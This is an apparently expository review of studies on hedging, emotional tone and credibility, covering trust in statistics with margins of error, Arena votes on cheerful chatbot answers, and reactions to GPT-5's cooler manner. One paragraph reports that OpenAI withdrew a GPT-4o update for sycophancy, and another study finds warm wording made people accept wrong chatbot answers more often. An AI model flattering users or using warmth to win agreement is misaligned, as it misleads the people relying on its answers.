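Official statistics allow a cleaner comparison because a writer can report the same number with or without its margin of error. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

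In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperatures. The text gave a number alone, with a range, or with the comment that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without a hedge, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the comment. Only the drop for the comment was statistically significant.

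The researchers then combined all four online experiments. They report each effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The last column below converts d into the chance that a random reader of the hedged version reports more trust than a random reader of the plain one, assuming ratings follow bell curves of equal width.

| Hedge | What people rated | d | Chance that the hedged version earns more trust |
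|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal statement | The number | −0.55 | 35% |
| Numerical range | The number | −0.15 | 46% |
| Verbal statement | The source | −0.21 | 44% |
| Numerical range | The source | −0.03 | 49% |

It is sensible to trust a number less when its margin of error is wide, because the number is less precise. Trust in the people who produced it is a better test of whether hedging harms credibility, and the range had almost no effect on that trust.

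Verbal hedges may have done more harm than numerical ranges because they gave readers less information. "Somewhat higher or lower" sets no limits, so a reader may imagine a much larger error than the range would allow. Compared with no hedge, the verbal statement increased the perceived uncertainty of the numbers about twice as much as the range did (d = 0.88 against 0.43). Changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot" had no significant effect on how uncertain the numbers seemed.

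A hedge can also be harmless because readers don't notice it. In the third experiment, "an estimated 116,000" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make the number seem less certain either. The fourth, a preregistered experiment with a national sample, tested "around 101,000" in an article about migration and found the same. An explicit verbal statement of uncertainty again lowered trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28, but no wording significantly changed trust in the civil servants responsible for it. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure less overall, but they reacted to the hedges the same way as everyone else.

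The BBC experiment tested the result outside the laboratory. Readers of a real article saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain without reducing trust in it or in the statisticians. However, the readers had volunteered for a survey. The range was also narrow, and a wider one might have bothered them more.

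Another kind of uncertainty in scientific findings comes from the limits of a study. *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories* distinguishes "lexical" hedges, such as "may" and "likely", from "discourse-based" ones, which disclose weaknesses in an experiment or doubts about whether its results apply elsewhere. A sentence such as "the trial included only men" can be worded with complete confidence and still give readers a reason for caution.

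Disclosing such limits can raise trust. For *Simplifying Science*, a doctoral thesis, Jensen (2007) had 910 undergraduates read news articles about cancer research with different amounts of uncertainty. The students found the scientists and journalists more trustworthy when the article contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who had done the research. Attributing it to outside scientists did not have the same benefit. Readers may see the researchers' own caveats as honesty and an outsider's as criticism. In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a follow-up experiment with 1,082 participants, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues found that hedged stories also left readers less fatalistic.

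Climate scientists can similarly gain credibility by expressing some uncertainty in their predictions, but *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* reports that this effect has limits.

### Hedging in disagreements

In an argument, a hedge can also show respect for the other person's view. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, trained an algorithm to recognise wording that makes a speaker seem willing to engage with opposing views. In policy discussions between government executives, partners saw those who scored higher as better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors whose posts scored higher received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. These results are correlations, and polite people may differ from others in other ways, so the researchers also taught writers a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm.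 Readers found the resulting messages more persuasive and were keener to work with the writers.

Hedges make a message seem more receptive, but apparently only slightly. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* lists the weights in an updated version of the algorithm, where a higher weight means that a feature makes a message seem more receptive. Agreement has a weight of 0.263 and acknowledgement 0.255, while hedges have 0.037 and expressions of subjectivity 0.047. (The example phrases for hedges and subjectivity appear to be swapped in the published list, but the two weights are so close that this hardly matters.) Negations such as "did not" have a weight of −0.071, so avoiding them may help more than adding "perhaps".

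Someone arguing with a parent who wants to buy a ten-year-old a phone might say, "I understand why you want to be able to reach her, and it might be better to wait." This reply contains an acknowledgement and a hedge, and the acknowledgement probably accounts for most of its effect. The benefits of the recipe therefore can't be credited to hedging, but they suggest that hedges needn't make a speaker less persuasive when the rest of the message shows that the speaker has listened.

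In the same research, experiments with American partisans showed that training one person in receptive language made their political opponent's language more receptive too. This finding addresses the worry that a receptive speaker will look weak and invite a more forceful reply.

### Who hedges, and what listeners rate

*The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* compared speakers with three levels of expertise and found that the effect of hedges on how authoritative a speaker seemed depended on the speaker's expertise. This may help explain why Jensen's scientists gained trust by admitting doubt. Readers already had reason to think the scientists knew their subject, while jurors know little about a witness beyond how the witness speaks.

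The effect of hedging probably also depends on which quality people rate. The courtroom studies used ratings of authoritativeness, which is close to how confident someone sounds, so hedges are likely to lower them. Trustworthiness includes honesty, which a speaker can demonstrate by admitting the limits of their knowledge. Van der Bles and colleagues found this kind of difference within single experiments, where the same verbal hedge reduced trust in the number more than twice as much as trust in its source.

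These conditions often change together from one field to another. Courtroom studies combine vague hedges with unfamiliar speakers and ratings of authority, while studies of science news combine specific caveats with expert sources and ratings of trust. Comparing the two fields can't show which difference matters most. The experiments on advice are more useful because Gaertig and Simmons changed only what the adviser was uncertain about. Their participants also chose between two advisers, which is the closest parallel to a rater choosing between two chatbot answers. If raters behave similarly, they should penalise "I'm not sure" but accept, or even prefer, an answer that confidently states the odds.

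## Emotional tone in votes on chatbot answers

In the largest public collection of votes, from Arena, voters choose cheerful answers more often than calm ones, so there is no sign there that raters reward emotionally muted language. The advantage of cheerful answers looks much smaller after adjustment for length and for which chatbot wrote the answer. It also seems to apply only to positive emotion, not to strong emotion in general.

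### How Arena measured tone

The main evidence is *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Arena's sentiment-control analysis, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues published in April 2025. They had noticed that newer chatbots sounded more expressive than older ones and wanted to know whether this raised the newer chatbots' rank. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to assign one of five tone labels to the chatbot's side of each conversation, and instructed it to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful or gloomy the subject was.

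The researchers then added the labels and an emoji count to the earlier LMSYS regression, which already adjusted for length and formatting. They also ran a version with only tone and emojis as style features.

| Tone label | What it covers | Coefficient | Coefficient without length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Extremely enthusiastic or cheerful | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | Friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
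| Neutral | Calm, factual, minimal emotion | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | Slightly dismissive, critical or frustrated | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | Angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Length has a coefficient of 0.2381, more than five times the size of any tone coefficient. The emoji coefficient is −0.0039, so emojis had almost no effect on votes apart from any cheerfulness they conveyed.

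Each coefficient is the change in d, the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, for one unit of a feature. Chen and colleagues don't state how large a unit of tone is, so any conversion to a probability depends on an assumption. Suppose a unit means one answer has the label and the other doesn't. Replacing a neutral answer with a very positive one then raises d by 0.0285 + 0.0258 = 0.0543, which raises the answer's chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 51.4%. Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation first, and in that case the same replacement would count as several units. If each label applied to only one of the two answers in 9% of votes, its standard deviation would be about 0.3, and the chance of winning would rise to about 54.5%.

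The effect of tone looks much larger in the same analysis's win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers did so 59% of the time. But these rates include no controls, so they also reflect how good the expressive chatbots were and how much they wrote. When the regression controlled for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which is more subdued in manner, rose.

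Tone can be closely tied to other features, as it was in the experimental Maverick's answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as judge to compare them with the public version's answers to the same prompts. The experimental version's answers were more enthusiastic, were longer, and used more bold and italic text, each in nearly every pair. Votes for that version therefore can't show which of these features people liked.

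In the two regressions across all the chatbots, the gap between neutral and very positive is 0.088 without controls for length and formatting and 0.054 with them. This suggests that nearly two fifths of the apparent effect of tone overlaps with length and formatting. The remaining gap could still reflect better content.

### Positive feeling or strong feeling?

Neutral answers beat negative ones 64% of the time and have the higher coefficient in both regressions. These results contradict Chen and colleagues' conclusion that people prefer emotional expression, whether positive or negative, to dry or purely factual answers.

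A liking for positive feeling fits the results better. It predicts that an answer's chances should rise from negative to neutral, then to positive and very positive, and they do in both the coefficients and the win rates. Most of the rise above neutral comes early. The step from neutral to positive is worth 0.040 in the main regression and the step from positive to very positive only 0.014, so a friendly manner seems to account for more of the advantage than exuberance does. (This comparison again assumes that the labels have similar units.)

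Very negative answers don't fit this order. They beat neutral answers 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time, but lose to both kinds of positive answer. Chen and colleagues sensibly suggest that some users ask for abuse. Someone who types "Roast me" and prefers a sarcastic reply to a calm one is voting for the reply that followed the request. That vote is weak evidence of how the same person would like to receive advice about a daughter's phone.

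The 54% may also be partly chance. The analysis gives no vote counts or margins of error, but it reports win rates to six decimal places, so possible counts can be worked out from them. The rate for very negative against positive answers, 0.402597, matches 31 wins in 77 contests. For very negative against neutral answers, the smallest count that fits is 304 wins in 563 contests. If that is the true count, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which just includes an even split. The real count could be larger, but very negative answers are clearly rare.

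The negative labels have another weakness as a test of emotional intensity. They describe dismissive, frustrated or angry answers, which voters may dislike simply because they are rude. An answer can also express strong negative feeling through sorrow at a user's bad news or indignation on the user's behalf. The classifier might well have labelled such answers "positive" because they are supportive, so the Arena results can't show how voters respond to them.

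### Warmth and enthusiasm in other datasets

Findeis and colleagues separated some of the qualities that Arena's labels combine. For each of 40 traits, such as enthusiasm and friendliness, a language model judged which of two replies showed more of it, and the researchers checked how often the human rater had preferred that reply. They applied this method to 10,000 English conversations on Arena from the summer of 2024, to PRISM, and to MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each pair.

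They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of choices agree no more often than chance. In their version, kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus one, so it can be converted into a win rate. The table covers only pairs in which the judge found a difference and the rater picked a winner.

| The reply that ... | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses a more enthusiastic tone | 58.5% | 73% | 56% |
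| expresses more emotion | 57.5% | 72% | 50% |
| has a friendlier tone | 53% | 71% | 61.5% |
| is more empathetic to the user | 53.5% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| is more verbose | 58% | 67.5% | 63.5% |

None of these figures is evidence that raters prefer the less emotional reply. The closest is PRISM, where many conversations concern values or divisive subjects and the reply that expressed more emotion won exactly half the time. Yet the same raters favoured friendly and empathetic replies by a clear margin. On sensitive subjects, people seem to want a considerate reply without caring much whether it expresses emotion.

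The large figures for MultiPref call for some caution because they are correlations not adjusted for length, and MultiPref's raters also chose the longer reply about two thirds of the time. The table also doesn't show how often the two replies differed in each trait. The judge found a difference in enthusiasm in only 16 to 19% of pairs, compared with about 95% for verbosity, so enthusiasm can't have decided most votes in any of the three collections.

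In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, tone appears to make almost no difference. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used software to label the emotion in chosen and rejected texts. Joy was the most common label in both groups. Chosen texts had slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger. Being chosen had a correlation of about 0.017 with positive sentiment and about −0.007 with polite expressions. If half of all texts were positive, a correlation of 0.017 would mean raters chose the positive ones about 51% of the time.

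This doesn't show that the crowdworkers were indifferent to tone. The correlation pools texts from every conversation, and sentiment differs far more between questions about holidays and burglary than between two answers to the same question. That variation dilutes any effect of tone within a pair. The paper's examples also include the whole conversation in the "chosen" and "rejected" texts. If the tone measures covered all of it, the shared turns would make the two groups look more alike than the final replies are. A better test would compare only the final replies within each pair. For now, HH-RLHF is weak evidence in either direction, though it rules out a large and obvious advantage for calm replies in that dataset.

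### The same answer in different tones

A small study by Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, is the closest match to a rater's task among the experiments that vary tone and hold information constant. The researchers wrote 12 situations based on real people's stories, including a promotion, a quarrel with parents, an illness and the death of a loved one. Language models drafted an unemotional, a moderately emotional and a deeply emotional reply for each, and the researchers edited the replies to keep length, facts and amount of advice similar. Fifty-one participants then chose the reply they preferred in each situation.

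The participants didn't favour muted replies. In the final ratings, the unemotional style averaged 4.96 for satisfaction, compared with 7.98 for the moderate style and 7.96 for the deeply emotional one. Nobody's stated preference moved towards the unemotional style during the study. The deeply emotional style divided people more than the moderate one. Nine participants who had expected to prefer deeply emotional replies switched to moderate ones after reading some, often because the deeply emotional ones seemed exaggerated or artificial, while 14 switched from moderate to deeply emotional.

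The preferred intensity also depended on the situation. Participants more often chose deep emotion for good news, such as a dream job, and moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes. They mostly chose deep or moderate emotion for a death, but relatively more moderate or unemotional answers for the end of a three-year relationship. The overall effect of the situation was statistically significant, but no difference between two situations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the ranking of situations may change in a larger sample.

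There are two reasons not to apply these results directly to people in distress. Participants read about somebody else's trouble, and a bereaved person might react differently to the same words. The unemotional replies also did not explicitly acknowledge feelings. A good answer to someone whose father has just died includes "I'm so sorry", so a low rating for the reply without it may reflect that omission as much as the flat wording.

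Raters also seem to distinguish between replies that all sound caring. *EmoStance* (2026) describes a system that controls the emotional orientation of an empathetic reply. Raters compared its replies blind with those of other empathetic systems and preferred them in 395 of the 635 comparisons that had a winner (62.2%). When judging whether the emotion was appropriate, they preferred its replies only 56.0% of the time, which is too close to half to rule out an even split. Because the other systems were also empathetic, these results don't show that raters want more emotion.

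Some people dislike any imitation of feeling. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, a minority of participants wanted a more "factual" or "logical" chatbot. One was annoyed that the reply was "trying so hard to convey a human emotion" when it could have provided useful ideas. This participant objected partly to human-like wording, which raters judge differently from warmth. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a paper on travel-planning chatbots, cites research in which emoticons raised perceived warmth but lowered perceived competence. If Arena's voters react the same way, the two effects might roughly cancel, which would fit the near-zero coefficient for emojis.

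A "neutral" condition in an experiment can differ from the one it is compared with in more than emotion, so the exact wording matters. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) prints the instructions for two voices in a randomised trial. The engaging voice was told to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was told to keep emotions in check, but also to be formal, concise and "distant". Someone who preferred the engaging voice might be reacting to its emotional intensity, to the neutral voice's impersonal tone, or to the engaging voice saying more.

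Warm wording can affect what people do with an answer as well as how much they like it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six difficult factual questions and a chatbot whose suggested answer was wrong half the time. Everyone could check the answer on the web. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words and emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The warm version contained the same facts but had extra sentences.

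Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral (p = .030). The coefficient was 0.72 in log-odds, so a person with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The coefficient for correct answers was almost as large, at 0.66, but narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the effect for all answers together. Warmth may thus have made people somewhat more agreeable in general, without making them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong was not significantly lower in the warm group.

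Yazan and colleagues measured reliance and didn't ask which version people preferred. Their study is still relevant to interpreting votes for cheerful answers, because if friendliness makes a claim easier to accept, raters who don't check the facts may overestimate a friendly reply's accuracy. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 compared with 5.66 for the warm one, which suggests that an ordinary chatbot's "neutral" manner isn't cold. An experiment with an emotionally flat version might find a larger effect.

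*Mind the Style* (2026), which reports a similar experiment, says, based on earlier research, that a friendly style may improve people's experience of a conversation without helping them complete a task, while a direct style may be efficient but less pleasant. A rater who votes after reading two answers has experienced their style but usually hasn't yet tried the advice.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

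In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o. In *OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT’s personality as users rage*, Griffin (2025) describes an immediate outcry. Many users found the new model distant and missed the warmth of the old one.

OpenAI quickly gave way, and on 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o (Willison, 2025). A week later the company said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*). The small changes included phrases such as "Good question", according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, and OpenAI said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy, the excessive agreement that had led it to withdraw a GPT-4o update that spring. In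 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced the next version of its most-used model as warmer still.

The episode shows that some people care a good deal about warmth, but not how common they are. The people who complained had chosen to use ChatGPT, had grown used to one model's manner and felt strongly enough to post about losing it. Satisfied users had little reason to post. Opinions also differed among people who did write about the change. A BGR writer didn't mind the colder personality, and Tom's Guide reported a backlash against the warmer one.

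Tone was also only one of several things that changed. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) lists complaints about shorter answers, slower responses and tighter limits on messages. Altman also said that the component that chose a model for each question had broken for part of a day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Arena's voters compare two unnamed answers without knowing about these problems, and they aren't losing a model they liked. Because they strongly favour longer answers, some of the disappointment with GPT-5 might have arisen even if its tone had been identical.

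Some experimental evidence supports separating self-selected users from everyone else. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day randomised trial that asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some were assigned to personal conversations, while others chose their own subject. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the first group and 9.6% in the second. The paper's title states its main finding. People who seek out a sympathetic chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how others would react to one.

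Later usage figures can understate how many people prefer a warmer tone. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. However, OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, while the percentage appears to cover all users, and many people never change a default setting. The newer models had also become warmer by then, so people who wanted warmth no longer needed GPT-4o.

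OpenAI has since adjusted the tone in both directions. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" on 22 January 2026 and "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. Users can now also set the level of warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use.

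## Emotional tone and the credibility of human speakers

Arena's voters like cheerful answers, but people can like an answer without believing it. Enthusiasm made readers more suspicious of a human writer in some experiments and made no difference in others. Listeners find women who report a rape less credible when the women stay calm. The effect of emotion on credibility depends on who is speaking and about what, so there is little support for a general rule that people find calm text more credible.

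### Enthusiasm in online health advice

The best evidence for such a rule comes from two German experiments. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, König and Jucks (2019) showed 270 students a health forum question about using brain scans and artificial intelligence to diagnose illnesses such as depression. The single reply, from a man called Johannes Becker, explained how the technology works. Half the students read a neutral explanation, and the others read the same text with nine additions, such as "I think the topic is fascinating!" Becker introduced himself either as a university scientist or as a lobbyist for companies that make imaging equipment.

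Enthusiasm reduced trust. The researchers had expected the opposite, partly because enthusiastic teachers tend to have more motivated students. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, König and Jucks (2020) then showed 242 students a reply recommending a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. This time the added words, such as "magnificent" and "brilliantly", praised a study of the drug.

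| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | 2019: neutral | 2019: enthusiastic | Partial eta squared | 2020: neutral | 2020: positive | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the message | 5.11 | 4.48 | .071 | 3.75 | 3.24 | .045 |
| Writer's expertise | 5.44 | 4.90 | .058 | 4.45 | 4.23 | .009 |
| Writer's manipulativeness | 2.70 | 3.85 | .191 | 4.18 | 4.93 | .076 |
| Writer's integrity | 4.67 | 4.42 | .017 | 4.00 | 3.51 | .045 |
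| Writer's benevolence | 4.40 | 4.10 | .028 | 3.68 | 3.31 | .025 |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one for expertise in 2020. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the wording accounts for, after excluding the effect of the writer's profession. A value of .071 means the wording accounts for about 7%, so most of the variation comes from differences between the students.

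If ratings follow a bell curve, as assumed for trust in official statistics, a random reader of the neutral reply would rate the message as more credible than a random reader of the enthusiastic reply would rate theirs about 65% of the time, and the writer as more expert about 64% of the time. The reader of the enthusiastic reply would rate the writer as more manipulative about 75% of the time. In the 2020 experiment, the corresponding figures are 62% for credibility and 66% for manipulativeness.

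The praise didn't significantly change what students concluded about the drug. Their agreement that it works averaged 3.80 after the neutral reply and 3.95 after the positive one. They trusted the writer less but accepted the claim about as much, so a lower credibility rating doesn't necessarily mean a text is less persuasive.

Neither experiment changed emotional intensity alone. All nine additions in 2019 refer to Becker ("I", "me" or "my"), so the enthusiastic reply was more personal as well as longer. The 2020 additions don't use the first person, but they add content. Calling a study's statistics "first-class", for example, is a claim about the evidence that a reader may reasonably doubt. In 2020, students rated even the neutral writer as fairly manipulative, perhaps because he was recommending a drug for a child.

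König and Jucks point out that positive language can strike readers as a sign of conviction or remind them of advertising. Praise for a drug is especially likely to sound like advertising. They also cite a study in which listeners trusted a podcast host more in an enthusiastic version of the recording than in a neutral one, so enthusiasm can increase trust when people are listening to an explanation.

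### Experiments that found little or no penalty

Many climate scientists worry that they will lose credibility if they show their feelings. To test this, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) asked 882 American adults to read a blog post by a fictional Professor Wilson in *Narratives of hope and concern?*. In the optimistic version he was "confident" that society could limit the danger, and in the pessimistic version he was "extremely scared". The neutral version only raised the question. On a seven-point scale, his credibility averaged 5.02 in the optimistic version, 5.01 in the pessimistic version and 4.86 in the neutral version, and the differences were not significant.

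A small sample could easily miss a real penalty, but here the averages and standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.2 points for each comparison with the neutral post. Since the emotional posts scored about 0.15 points higher, any true penalty for emotion is unlikely to exceed about 0.05 points. By comparison, the German students' ratings of message credibility fell by 0.63 and 0.51 points.

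The choice of questions may explain part of the contrast. Van Eck and van der Meer's credibility scale includes whether Wilson seems sensitive and concerned about society, as well as expert and honest. A scientist who is openly frightened for the planet could score higher on some of these qualities and lower on others, leaving the average unchanged.

The researchers also varied the rest of the post. Some readers saw Wilson's personal story about a heat wave that closed his children's school, and others saw statistics about heat waves. Readers of the story found Wilson more credible when he was optimistic (5.18) than when he was neutral (4.70). For readers of the statistics, his tone had no significant effect on his credibility, but they were more willing to take action on climate change after the neutral version than after the optimistic one (4.24 against 3.77).

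*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used GPT-4o to rephrase arguments at different levels of emotional intensity while preserving their meaning. People mostly found the versions equally convincing. When emotion did matter, it helped more often than it hurt, especially in political debates.

False news headlines are an exception. In the preprint of *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the emotional language in false headlines but kept the factual claim the same. Without a fact-check, participants believed the more emotional version significantly less. Distrust of emotional wording helped readers here, but it would mislead them if it also made them doubt true headlines.

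The distrust may also be temporary. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research in which people doubted sensational headlines at first but later came to believe the claims. A rater who judges a text right after reading it would record only the initial doubt.

### Complainants in court and employees at an inquiry

In sexual assault cases, a calm manner can make a complainant seem less credible. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined 20 studies with 3,128 participants, including police officers, judges, members of the public and mock jurors. Participants found distressed complainants more credible than those who controlled their emotions. The effect was small to moderate, and the researchers found no evidence that it differed between professionals and lay people, or between participants who read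 about a complainant and those who watched her.

A complainant's emotional manner is unrelated to her honesty or accuracy. In a statement from the University of Queensland (2019), Nitschke noted that many complainants don't become distressed when they give evidence. The preference for distressed complainants may therefore help explain why so many rape cases never end in a conviction.

At work, showing emotion seems to have the opposite effect. *The influence on perceptions of truthfulness of the emotional expressions shown* (David, Hareli and Hess, 2015) used videos of an inquiry into a software upgrade that had crashed a customer's system. An actor playing the technician took responsibility, blamed his supervisor or said he didn't know what had happened. He delivered each explanation neutrally, angrily or with shame, using the same script each time so that only his manner conveyed the emotion.

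Participants believed the neutral technician most. On a scale from 0 to 6, belief averaged 4.10 for the neutral delivery, 3.36 for shame and 3.31 for anger. In a second study with two actors, the averages were 4.24, 3.41 and 3.08. Participants in both studies were also more willing to consider promoting the neutral technician.

David and colleagues found no sign that shame made a confession more convincing or that anger made a denial more convincing. Anger did less harm to a speaker's credibility when other evidence supported the account. Belief in the angry technician averaged 3.46 when another employee had given the same account and 2.74 when participants had no such confirmation.

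These results are a weak guide to written text. A speaker can hide anger without changing any words, but a writer has to change or remove words to make a text calmer, which may also alter its meaning. A neutral face and voice may also suggest that a speaker isn't nervous, which readers can't judge in the same way from a typed answer.

### Moderate emotion in product reviews

Product reviews are closer to chatbot answers, since people read them for advice and vote on whether they are helpful. In *Keep Your Cool or Let It Out*, Yin, Bond and Zhang (2017) studied arousal, the energy of an emotion, which is close to emotional intensity. They expected reviews with moderate arousal to seem more helpful than very calm or very excited ones.

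Their first study covered 414,336 reviews from Apple's App Store that had received at least one helpful vote. Software gave each review an arousal score by averaging dictionary ratings of its words from 1 (passive) to 3 (active). After adjustment for length, star rating, total votes and other features, the part of the model that depends on arousal, a, was:

log of expected helpful votes = 2.979a − 0.883a² + other terms

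This curve peaks at 2.979 / (2 × 0.883), or about 1.69. The average review scored 1.68, so typical reviews were already close to the peak. The curve is also quite flat there, so a review one standard deviation (0.12) from the peak would receive only about 1.3% fewer helpful votes, and a review two standard deviations away about 5% fewer. With so many reviews, even an effect this small is statistically significant, but it would rarely change whether readers found a review helpful.

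The researchers also ran experiments. In one, they kept the description of an app the same and added emotion in stages. Each of the 157 students read several reviews, including one at each level of emotion.

| Emotion in the review | Example of the closing words | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No emotional sentence | This is convenient for trip planning. | 6.10 |
| Low | I am pleased. | 6.61 |
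| Moderate | I am pleased! | 6.56 |
| High | I am PLEASED!!! | 5.53 |

Students found an app review more helpful when it included a short expression of feeling, such as "I am pleased", even though those words give no information about the app. Adding a few exclamation marks made no significant difference, but capital letters and many exclamation marks made the review seem less helpful.

Yin and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much effort readers think the writer made. A flat review can look as though the writer hardly cared, and a review full of capitals can look like an outburst. Students thought that writers of highly emotional reviews had made less effort than writers of moderately emotional ones, which partly accounted for the lower helpfulness ratings. Readers may misjudge effort, since typing "I am pleased" takes almost none.

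The particular emotion matters as well as its intensity. Yin, Bond and Zhang (2014), in *Anxious or Angry?*, found that anxiety and anger, both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, could affect a review's perceived helpfulness differently. Helpfulness votes may also be a poor measure of influence. In *Anger in Consumer Reviews*, Yin, Bond and Zhang question the common assumption that the reviews readers find most helpful have the greatest effect on what they buy, and suggest that angry reviews may be an exception.

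### Calm words in successful arguments

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". A delta records a self-reported change of mind, whereas most credibility experiments use ratings.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan et al., 2016) paired each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion that used similar words, giving 3,456 pairs for its main analysis. The researchers scored each argument's arousal from its individual words, counting "librarian" as calm and "terrorism" as arousing. Successful arguments used calmer words. The difference remained when the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, so length doesn't explain it. Successful arguments also tended to begin more calmly.

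A word's score depends partly on what it refers to. "Terrorism" counts as arousing even in a dry sentence about insurance, while "librarian" counts as calm even in "I am absolutely delighted with this librarian." Pairing similar arguments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The result is therefore better evidence for using calm words than for hiding one's feelings.

Successful arguments also contained more hedges in total, but they were longer, so they would contain more even if their writers hedged at the same rate. The difference was not significant in the shortened replies. Tan and colleagues caution that cutting a reply can remove the passages that matter, so hedges may still help by making an argument easier to accept, but the data don't show whether they do.

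Emotion plays a smaller role in a newer analysis of the same collection. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used a language model to label the strategies in each reply, then estimated how well each strategy predicted a delta. The coefficient for emotional appeals was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.86 for conceding a point, 0.39 for showing empathy, and −0.37 for directly challenging the poster's argument.

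The near-zero result for emotional appeals is weak evidence that emotion is harmless. The category was rare and also included personal attacks and rhetorical questions, so the effects of useful and harmful kinds of emotion may have cancelled out. Empathy, which often involves warm language, had its own category. The analysis suggests that an arguer can be considerate without being emotionally flat, and that calm wording alone doesn't make up for treating the other person as an opponent.

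### Do listeners penalise unexpected emotion?

Expectancy could explain why calmness helps some speakers and harms others. Listeners expect an amount of emotion that suits a person's role and situation, and they trust the person less when the emotion doesn't fit. Most people expect a woman describing a rape to be distressed and an employee at a formal inquiry to be composed. Calmness would then harm the woman's credibility and help the employee's, as the experiments found.

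The results for scientists fit less well. In the 2019 health experiment, enthusiasm lowered the scientist's integrity rating from 4.79 to 4.28 and his benevolence rating from 4.50 to 3.93. The lobbyist's ratings barely changed. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be objective, while enthusiasm seems natural in a lobbyist. But they had used a version of expectancy to predict the opposite before seeing the results, because highly credible speakers are supposed to have more freedom in how they express themselves.

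The difference between scientists and lobbyists did not recur in 2020. The American readers didn't penalise Professor Wilson for emotion either, although they should expect objectivity from him too. Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that readers accept a scientist as either a neutral expert or a concerned citizen, as long as the tone matches the story. This could explain why optimism helped when Wilson described his family's experience. But neutrality should then also have helped when he gave statistics, and there tone made no significant difference to his credibility.

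Product reviews allow a fairer test because Yin and colleagues made their prediction in advance. They predicted that emotion would have a larger effect in reviews of practical products, where it should attract more attention because it is less common than in reviews of products bought for pleasure. The App Store data supported this, but a survey using 400 of the reviews did not. In an experiment, helpfulness rose from 5.39 to 6.25 and then fell to 5.70 as emotion increased in reviews of a reference app. It hardly changed for a fish-pond simulation, but the difference between the two apps was not statistically significant (p = .11).

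Expectations may also vary between websites. *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content* (Jenkins, Ilicic and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study in which students trusted personal language more on Facebook than on Twitter, while the reverse was true of factual, impersonal language. Perhaps they thought of Facebook as a place for friends and Twitter as a place for news, though this explanation, too, was devised after the result was known.

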